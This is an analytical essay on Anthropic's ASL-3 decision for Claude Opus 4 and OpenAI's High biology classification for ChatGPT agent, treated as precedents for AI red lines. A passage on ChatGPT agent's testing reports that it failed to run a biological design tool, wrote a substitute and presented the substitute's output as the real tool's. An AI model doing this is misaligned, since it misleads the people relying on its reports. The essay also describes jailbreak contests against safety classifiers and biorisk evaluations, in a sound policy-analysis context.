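# Developers' first capability-threshold determinations as precedents for AI red lines

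## What is a capability-threshold determination, and how can it become a precedent?

In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI did much the same for biological and chemical weapons with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. Neither company said that its model had reached that level of danger. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it lacked "definitive evidence".

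Each of these was a capability-threshold determination, a developer's public decision about where a named model stands relative to a level of dangerous ability that the developer described beforehand. These decisions interest people outside the two companies because anyone who wants binding limits on AI has to say where the limits lie, and these are early cases of a developer comparing a real model with a written threshold.

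### The parts of a frontier safety framework

Both companies acted under a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The non-profit evaluator METR proposed the idea in 2023. Twelve developers had published such a policy by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds.

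A determination starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, including who the attacker is, what route they take, and which step they cannot manage alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force for Claude Opus 4, required staff to argue that they had mapped the most likely and most consequential routes and tested every substantial one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a danger most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

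A capability threshold is based on the threat model and is the level of ability that would get the attacker past the hard step. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The baseline was what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools of 2021. Researchers call this gain over a baseline "uplift". Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", and Anthropic conceded in a footnote that its comparison "is hard to make in practice".

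Evaluations are tests that help determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both test versions of the model that rarely refuse requests, because someone who stole the model or a determined user might get around its refusals. Anthropic's policy called for a full round of testing when a model was notably more capable than the last one that had been fully tested, which could mean four times the effective training compute or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, and can add "deep dives" such as expert probing or laboratory studies by third parties. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

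The developer then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI describes this decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Anthropic required its staff to show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This is a precautionary determination, in which the developer applies the safeguards because it cannot rule out the danger. OpenAI's list of outcomes does not include this option, but the list is only illustrative, so OpenAI broke no rule when it treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution. The decision did fill a gap in the written procedure, as court decisions also do.

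The last step is to apply safeguards, some of which protect the deployed product against misuse, for example by blocking dangerous answers, while others protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical, which is more severe.

### Thresholds and red lines

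A capability threshold describes something a model can do and requires the developer to protect the model in a specified way if it can do it. Reaching the threshold breaks no promise. A red line is a limit on the behaviour, use or development of AI that nobody may ever cross. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, requires signatories to define tiers of risk that include at least one their model has not yet reached. This requirement suits a series of thresholds, where the next one should always be defined in advance, but it would be strange to apply it to prohibitions.

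Still, a treaty could turn a threshold into a red line. Suppose a developer has promised to apply ASL-3 safeguards to any model that could significantly help a novice build a biological weapon. A treaty could forbid every developer to release such a model without safeguards of that strength, while leaving the capability itself lawful. Or it could forbid anyone to build the model at all. OpenAI's Critical threshold is closest to this stricter version. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the company can end the halt by writing the missing standard.

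Either conversion would also have to remove an exception that both companies kept, because a limit that loosens once another developer ignores it is not yet a red line. Anthropic reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so endangered the world. OpenAI reserved a similar option, on condition that it announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer. These terms are understandable for a company with competitors.

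### Why no determination binds anyone

A court's precedent has force partly because someone other than the judge wrote the law, the judge has no stake in the outcome, and lower courts must follow the ruling or explain why the new case differs. In a capability-threshold determination, the developer writes the rule, decides its own case, and may change both the rule and the decision.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) made the final decision on a model. They also resolved any unintended ambiguity in the policy's text and proposed amendments, which the board approved after consulting an outside trust. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it, though a committee of the board can review leadership's decisions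 and the board can reverse them. Both companies provide for outside expert advice, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual third-party review, limited to whether it had followed its procedures.

Both developers changed their rules shortly before their decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow the release of High-capability models with sufficient safeguards. It had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under the new terms three months later. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the capabilities in question did not warrant protection against them. Eight days later it announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Both changes may have been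 sensible, but a developer that can change its own rules just before a decision cannot expect others to treat that decision as a settled precedent.

### Five routes to influence

Decisions can guide people they do not bind. The legal economist Louis Kaplow observed in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) that even enforcement agencies' public statements tend to influence later behaviour to some degree. A developer's determination could do so in at least five ways.

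A developer's first determination might become a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who want to coordinate but cannot confer will often settle on whatever option stands out. When he asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York with no place arranged, many chose Grand Central Station. Developers and governments looking for a common line might likewise settle where the first company drew one, because everybody knows about it. But focal limits work best when they are all-or-nothing. Schelling used the example of poison gas in warfare, where both armies can recognize a limit of "no gas" but would argue about how much "some gas" allows. "Meaningful assistance to a novice" is similarly a matter of degree. The event itself could stand out instead, because it involves a known company applying known safeguards to a named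 model.

Lawmakers who need a definition may copy an existing one. Anthropic hoped for this, describing its approach as "exportable" and a possible source of insights for regulation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But a legislature can borrow a framework's structure without adopting its thresholds. For example, the passage of SB 53 that METR quotes requires a large developer to publish how it defines and assesses "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". Laws can also influence companies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements.

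A third possibility is industry custom. If enough developers respond to similar findings with similar safeguards, those safeguards become what is expected of a careful company, and a court may take that into account when another company is accused of carelessness. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, encouraged this in *Risky Business*, which called the ChatGPT agent classification a best practice that other developers could follow. OpenAI's system card for its next major model, *GPT-5*, treated the model as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent" and repeated the earlier hedge almost word for word. So far this is only one company's practice, and it would become an industry custom only if other developers adopted it.

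Determinations could also help fix the meaning of vague legal words such as "reasonable" or "catastrophic". Kaplow imagines a law against releasing hazardous substances that does not list them. If everybody knows that the adjudicator will probably rely on a recent government study of the dangers, the law works almost as if it contained the study's list. A well-documented determination could serve the same purpose, though a judge would have more reason to discount it because it was written by a company that the law regulates.

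Finally, a determination shows that the people with the closest access to a model thought the danger near enough to justify extra protection. A government can learn from that regardless of where the company set its threshold. OpenAI's procedure allows for similar learning, since its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already present from other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A determination is less informative when the developer concludes only that it cannot exclude the danger. Anthropic came to see its own determinations this way. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February 2026, that the hope of using thresholds to build consensus about risk mostly "did not play out in practice", and that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action across the industry.

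### Fixing lines in advance, or case by case

Kaplow's analysis, first set out in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), helps in deciding whether red lines should grow out of decisions like these or be written down first. He calls a legal command a rule to the extent that its content exists before people act, and a standard to the extent that an adjudicator supplies the content afterwards. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to do the studies, but less work to follow and apply. They therefore suit situations that recur often, while standards suit situations so varied that any one of them may never arise. Kaplow describes precedent as converting a standard into a rule, perhaps only partly. "No AI that seriously helps bioterrorists" is a standard, and each determination that others accept would convert a little more of it into a rule.

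One reason to fix the lines in advance is that a dozen or more developers face the same question about biology with each major model, and Kaplow expects rules to be worthwhile when a question recurs this often. Waiting also leaves everyone without guidance in the meantime. He adds that many precedents are set with little more information than existed at the outset, and that a commissioned study may teach more than the one case that happens to arise. An early rule can also be changed later, as legislatures often do with detailed tax codes. Another argument is stronger for AI than for most of Kaplow's examples. A company that decides where the line falls while a finished model awaits release has a strong incentive to place it just beyond that model's capabilities, and if it errs, no later judgment may be able to repair the harm.

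Anthropic's experience is evidence against this. It wrote its thresholds before it had models near them, and then found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models came to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, but it remained unclear whether they were actually dangerous. A red line based on those tests would have banned models on evidence that Anthropic itself considered inconclusive. Kaplow's framework also offers some support. His preference for rules is clearest where the law judges conduct after the fact. When a decision concerns future conduct, as with a licence, people get the answer before they act either way, so the difference between a rule and a standard may not matter. A determination resembles a licence because it comes before release. Precise rules can also be easier to evade, as Kaplow notes of tax, and a developer that knows the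 exact test can tune a model to stop just short of it.

The comparison with licensing fails because the developer judges its own case. Deciding case by case therefore looks defensible as a way to learn how much help counts as "significant", but much weaker as a way to choose who makes that judgement. Governments could settle in advance who decides, what the developer must publish and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, while leaving the measurement of "significant" help to be worked out case by case. None of those rules has to wait for better biology tests.

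### Five tests

A determination that is to guide anyone other than its author would need to do well on five counts.

1. **A public definition.** Outsiders must be able to read the line against which the developer measured the model. Anthropic published CBRN-3 but treated its list of the specific capabilities of concern as sensitive, to share only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.
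2. **Disclosed evidence.** Others need enough of the results to be able to disagree with the conclusion. Some secrecy is unavoidable with weapons-related tests, so this is a matter of degree.
3. **Reasons that transfer to other models.** "Our tests of this model were inconclusive" gives the next developer little to work with. An explanation of which ability removes which obstacle for an attacker gives it a good deal more.
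4. **Stability.** Kaplow cites a comparison of precedent to a capital stock that depreciates. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them later than the Claude Opus 4 decision.
5. **A consequence that follows.** The finding has to change what the developer does, and the next similar finding has to change it in the same way. For ChatGPT agent, Fortune (2025) reported, the safeguards included refusals of suspicious prompts and expert review of flagged requests. If a later model received the same label and no such treatment, other developers would learn that the label costs nothing.

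## Why did Anthropic activate ASL-3 protections in May 2025?

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because its policy required staff to show that a model was safe enough without them, and they could not show this for Opus 4. After its previous release, the company had also decided to apply these protections to its next top model even if it had not yet established that they were needed.

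### What staff had to show

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) words the CBRN-3 threshold in two slightly different ways. The main text refers to help with making or obtaining the weapons and deploying them, while in the appendix help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them is enough. A model that only helped someone plan how to acquire a weapon would meet the appendix's wording but perhaps not the main text's. Anthropic's most informative experiment measured this kind of planning.

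To keep a model on the older ASL-2 protections, staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold unless widely available methods of improving finished models advanced surprisingly fast. They had to map the threats, produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period" in which it would apply the stronger protections because it could not rule out the risk, even though models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold.

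### Why Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed

Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. The first results were hard to interpret, so the testing team and an internal team assigned to criticise its work argued over them in several rounds. People using the model had done somewhat better on stand-in weapons tasks. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections.

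It then decided to put stronger protections on its next, most advanced model in any case. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to have to improve them through use. Preparation therefore partly explains the May 2025 activation. But the tests still mattered, because Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Claude Opus 4, on ASL-2.

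### The evidence

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, on which a low score shows that a model falls short of a capability threshold, from rule-in tests, which have to show that the model has crossed it. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold is much harder and usually takes an experiment with people. Anthropic concentrated on ruling dangers out, so most of its evidence is about whether Claude Opus 4 could be shown to fall short of the threshold, and much less is about whether the model was actually dangerous.

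In the main experiment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

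Anthropic had decided that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a gain of 5 times would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's gain was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. That caution was reasonable, because each average had a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans would have put Claude Opus 4 above 2.8. The grading was not very stable either. Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain was about 2.1 times at its release, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, but 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated marking scheme.

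The upper line was also flawed, because no model could have reached a gain of 5 times. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic offered an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. As it turned out, the trial could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it could not have shown that a model had crossed the upper line.

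Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models for three days. They reported on whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk, with no set pass mark. They found substantially increased risk from Claude Opus 4 at certain steps toward a weapon, and smaller improvements in Claude Sonnet 4. Both models made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

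The remaining tests for ASL-3 were mostly automated, and their results were mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Clears a model below 50%; counts towards ASL-3 above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
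| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Approaching human level |

The two new models differed most on the long virology tasks, where the scores allow for five attempts. They hardly differed on the questions with images, since even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on those. Both did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the knowledge questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

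Anthropic did not rely on these lines alone, but on an overall judgement that Claude Opus 4 was clearly more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and that Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Claude Opus 4 received the protections even though it stayed within the acceptable range in the human trial. Claude Sonnet 4 did not receive them, although it landed in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Claude Sonnet 4, but it did not expect more testing to change the outcome.

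Anthropic's judgement was almost entirely about biology. The company ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration assessed nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

It is also uncertain how much we can learn about a real attack from a written plan. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, published soon after the release, the research institute Epoch AI asked whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. Epoch noted that models already had near-perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests. In September 2025, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic called trials like its own "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on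 skill, access to materials and persistence. It also described a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested to Anthropic that lack of hands-on skill may stop fewer novices than many experts believe. The pilot is weak evidence either way, because it involved only eight people and basic procedures.

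Even so, Anthropic had more evidence than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers in *Human uplift trials* (2025) and found such trials only for Anthropic.

### What changed for the model

The largest change to the product was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude Opus 4's replies in real time and block dangerous answers. They initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests.

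The deployment safeguards are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its defences on almost any question in a field. Anthropic focuses on these because it expects a novice attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that works once is of little use. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an earlier public contest in which 339 people got past a version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past it on all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, and the company acknowledged that they might be easier to beat.

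Anthropic therefore planned for failures. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, ran slower and more accurate checks on past conversations, and paid contractors to watch forums and black markets. It expected to be able to retrain the classifiers within days of finding a jailbreak. It estimated that a highly effective jailbreak would be publicly available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. Anthropic thus considered its standard met even if a well-informed attacker could get past the main defence up to a fifth of the time.

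Some customers, such as biology researchers, have legitimate work that the classifiers would block. Anthropic can exempt them after checking that their organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor them and can switch the classifiers back on.

To protect the weights from theft, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out under these limits, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. The limits were only preliminary in May 2025. About 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security, just within the 5 to 10% that the company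 had expected ASL-3 to require.

### What the protections did not cover

Anthropic did not design the new product safeguards to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to keep users from getting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also did not design the security controls to withstand a government that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic wrote that protection was weaker against an attacker who needed only a little help or who took a route to a weapon that it had not studied. It thought both cases were less likely but was not sure.

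These limits depend on how Anthropic interpreted its own rule. The policy required measures that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that the rule could also be read to require protection against unlikely paths, or safeguards that never fail, but rejected those readings because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, but a regulator that adopted the same words might well read them more strictly.

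Anthropic said that it was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 and might withdraw the ASL-3 protections, returning the model to ASL-2, if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. In September 2025 it was still applying the protections to the Claude Opus 4 family, and to no other models.

Anthropic also withheld its detailed threat models, to avoid encouraging misuse, and some test thresholds and results, although it gave its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. The policy requires "a compelling case" that the company has mapped the ways an attacker could misuse a model. The public version of the safeguards report has only one line under that requirement, stating that the details are internal. The secrecy is understandable, but the public has to take on trust the threat modeling behind the choice of tests and safeguards.

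### Did Anthropic lower the bar first?

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended the ASL-3 security standard, which until then had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The amendment extended the exclusion to any employee with standing access to systems that process the weights, or with the right to request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" on its policy page.

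Anthropic argued that CBRN-3 is about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights would not change the risk much. This reasoning is fairly persuasive for biological weapons, but it leaves two problems. First, a single thief could publish the weights, which would give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Anthropic considered this possibility in its safeguards report and judged it unlikely, partly because the weights are hard to steal. Second, outside criminals, whom the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account. Requiring a second person's approval reduces that danger but does not remove it.

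The timing of the amendment is harder to defend. Once Anthropic could not clear a model, its policy required it to meet the ASL-3 standard promptly or take equally strong interim measures. If it reached that point before the amendment on 14 May, the stricter standard applied until then. Anthropic explained the substance of the amendment in its changelog, but not the timing. Its account of the decision also does not give the date when it concluded that it could not clear Claude Opus 4, so outsiders cannot check whether it broke its rules.

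### The promise to define ASL-4

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), argued that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. For biology, the threshold was substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. But as Lovely pointed out, the company had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing a threshold, and the policy did not include them. Anthropic also left the description of ASL-4 safeguards for a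 future update.

Anthropic had dropped the promise about evaluations openly, but not prominently. In the changelog for 31 March 2025, it wrote that keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Its website summary of that version mentions the new thresholds but not the dropped promise. When it rewrote the policy in 2026, Anthropic said it had intentionally left ASL-4 and beyond "largely undefined" until it knew more about models at those levels.

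Critics are therefore right that Anthropic did not keep the promise as made, but the claim that ASL-4 had no definition at all goes too far. The gap mattered in practice because Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 to release it under ASL-3, and one of the tests it used, on creative biology, had no clear pass mark. The company treated that test as weak evidence and relied more on others, including an expert's finding that the model was unlikely to help specialists much with new weapons. Arguably, the promise never took effect, since Anthropic never found that Claude Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold. If other developers accepted that reading, they could postpone any duty tied to a threshold by declining to say that a model had reached it.

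### What others could reuse

Another developer or a regulator could compare models as Anthropic did without access to its confidential information. Anthropic ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4, its predecessor and a weaker model from the same generation, which gave it useful evidence even though nobody knew exactly what level of capability would be dangerous. Others could also match their safeguards to the threat as Anthropic did. If novices need help over many weeks, a developer should worry most about jailbreaks that keep working, and should budget for finding and fixing them. Anthropic's early start is also worth copying, because a company that begins building classifiers and security controls only after a worrying test result will finish its model before those protections are ready.

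The two-line test design needs some changes before others adopt it. A decision-maker should check that a model could reach the upper line, and should state in advance what happens to a model that scores between the two lines. The figures of 2.8 and 5 are of little use elsewhere for now. Anthropic derived them from an unpublished threat analysis, and it relies on a probabilistic model to estimate what a better plan on paper means for a real attack. A government would need to see both the analysis and the probabilistic model before writing such numbers into a rule.

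## Why did OpenAI classify ChatGPT agent as High in biology?

OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High because it believed that several small improvements could together have taken its models over the threshold. On most biology tests, the agent scored about the same as o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier and placed below High. Anthropic had evidence from a trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 came close to a threshold it had set. OpenAI published nothing comparable, so its decision depended more on judgement than Anthropic's did.

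### The warning in June 2025

OpenAI had told the public on 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that upcoming models would probably reach the High level. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors" to o3, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

OpenAI thought it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards had to be. It conceded that its tests relied on hard-to-check assumptions about making weapons. It was investing in laboratory studies of what novices could do with a model's help, but it was building safeguards without waiting for the results.

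OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" do severe harm with biology, but that it had chosen to be cautious. That wording summarized the High threshold loosely, since it left out the threshold's comparison with the tools of 2021.

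### How OpenAI reaches a determination

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. For a High model, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how someone could use the product to cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group uses these reports to advise the company's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

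For ChatGPT agent, the group recommended the High classification and found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the Safeguards Report without the details that might help an attacker. It did not describe the group's discussion or say whether anyone disagreed. The system card compares the agent's scores with those of human experts, but OpenAI did not say what score it would have counted as crossing the threshold. Outsiders can therefore see much of the evidence, but not how the group reached its conclusion from it.

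### What the tests showed

OpenAI's own tests of the unguarded agent barely separate it from o3:

| Test | Human experts | ChatGPT agent and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-answer questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | No comparison given | Both above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Average of 40% | Both above the average; the agent no better than earlier models |
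| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median of 42%; consensus of 54% | The agent ahead of o3, but both below the median |
| Questions on obscure and hands-on knowledge | 80th percentile at 63%; consensus of 80% | Both above 63%, neither above 80% |

Even on the protocol questions, the agent led only because OpenAI had revised o3's score down. In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for a version of o3 with web access, which was higher than the agent's score in July. By then it had lowered o3's figure, after more work to exclude answers that the model could have found online.

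Outside testers saw more of a difference between the agent and o3. Eight staff members of SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found the two roughly equal except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison favoured the agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, and ten questions is a very small sample. But SecureBio's virologists also noticed that the agent could handle several linked requests in one go and find information in obscure publications. SecureBio concluded that the ability to search and combine sources gave the agent some "qualitatively new capabilities" that would be useful to an attacker.

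ChatGPT agent was also unreliable during testing. Partway through, it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running a long chain of searches, and it then did worse than o3 on two of SecureBio's question sets. On another task, it failed to run a biological design tool, wrote its own substitute and presented the substitute's output as the real tool's. The results are hard to interpret because a more stable version might have scored higher.

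OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unguarded agent. They rated its success at 7.7 out of 10 on average and thought its knowledge was close to a specialist's, but found it weaker when it had to act by itself. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could set back even someone with some experience by months. The High threshold is about novices, so this evidence falls somewhat short of it. Other experts, from the company Signature Science, checked whether the agent reached the more severe Critical level and rated none of its answers that high.

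Research published after OpenAI's decision fits the experts' view that practical skill was still a barrier. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks to 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models while the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI outperformed both an internet-only group and experts on biology tasks done at a computer. Together, the results suggest that the models of the time had narrowed the gap in knowledge much more than the gap in laboratory skill.

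### Why ChatGPT agent and not o3?

It is not obvious why ChatGPT agent needed High safeguards and o3 did not. By early 2025, o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). OpenAI wrote in o3's system card that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but its Safety Advisory Group placed o3 below High. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticises OpenAI for not explaining how its biology results led to the "cusp" judgement.

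The agent's tools may partly explain why OpenAI classified it differently from o3. The agent could browse, run code and work through long tasks, and SecureBio's testers thought this mattered. But OpenAI had also tested o3 with web access, and OpenAI's seven experts found the agent weakest at the kind of independent work that was supposed to be new. The tools are a reason for more concern about the agent than about o3, but probably not for classifying them differently.

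OpenAI pointed to the trend in its models' capabilities. Each recent gain "may appear minor" by itself, it wrote, but together such gains could take a model across the threshold. This is a good argument against judging a model only by comparison with its predecessor, because a company that did so could cross any threshold in steps too small to notice. But it does not show that the threshold lay between o3 and ChatGPT agent. If earlier models were already close to the threshold, the same caution could have applied to them.

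The decision makes more sense if OpenAI had changed its test from whether a model had reached High to whether it could rule that out. In April the group found that o3 had not reached High. In July OpenAI applied the High safeguards although it could not say whether the agent had reached High. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* later described this as a general practice, stating that the company had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. By that test o3 would probably have been High as well. OpenAI did not revisit o3's classification, and the July system card still described o4-mini, a smaller model released with o3, as not High.

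Another possibility is that OpenAI waited to classify a model as High until it had the safeguards. Under the framework, it cannot release a High model without them, so a company that is not ready has a reason to find that its model falls just short. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and the evidence is circumstantial. By June, the company had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and used them to "work out the kinks" in its human review, and the board committee had reviewed the plan. A month later, OpenAI made its first High classification, for a product released with the full set of safeguards. This may have been sensible preparation, since staff are supposed to start on safeguards before a model formally reaches a threshold, but it makes the date of the decision weak evidence of when the danger appeared.

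### A safety case that depends on safeguards

Before ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe to release because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that the models' "own limitations" had been the source of its confidence, even without safeguards. o3 did have safeguards, including a monitor that would have caught all but 4 of 309 unsafe conversations in a simulation, but OpenAI did not have to prove that they were sufficient or produce a Safeguards Report for the model.

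Once OpenAI treated the agent as High, it could no longer cite the model's limitations as evidence of safety. It had to assume that an unprotected version could help a novice make a weapon, and show that users could not get that help from the product. A serious flaw in the safeguards would therefore undermine the whole argument for release. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that safeguards had become "an operational requirement", in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*.

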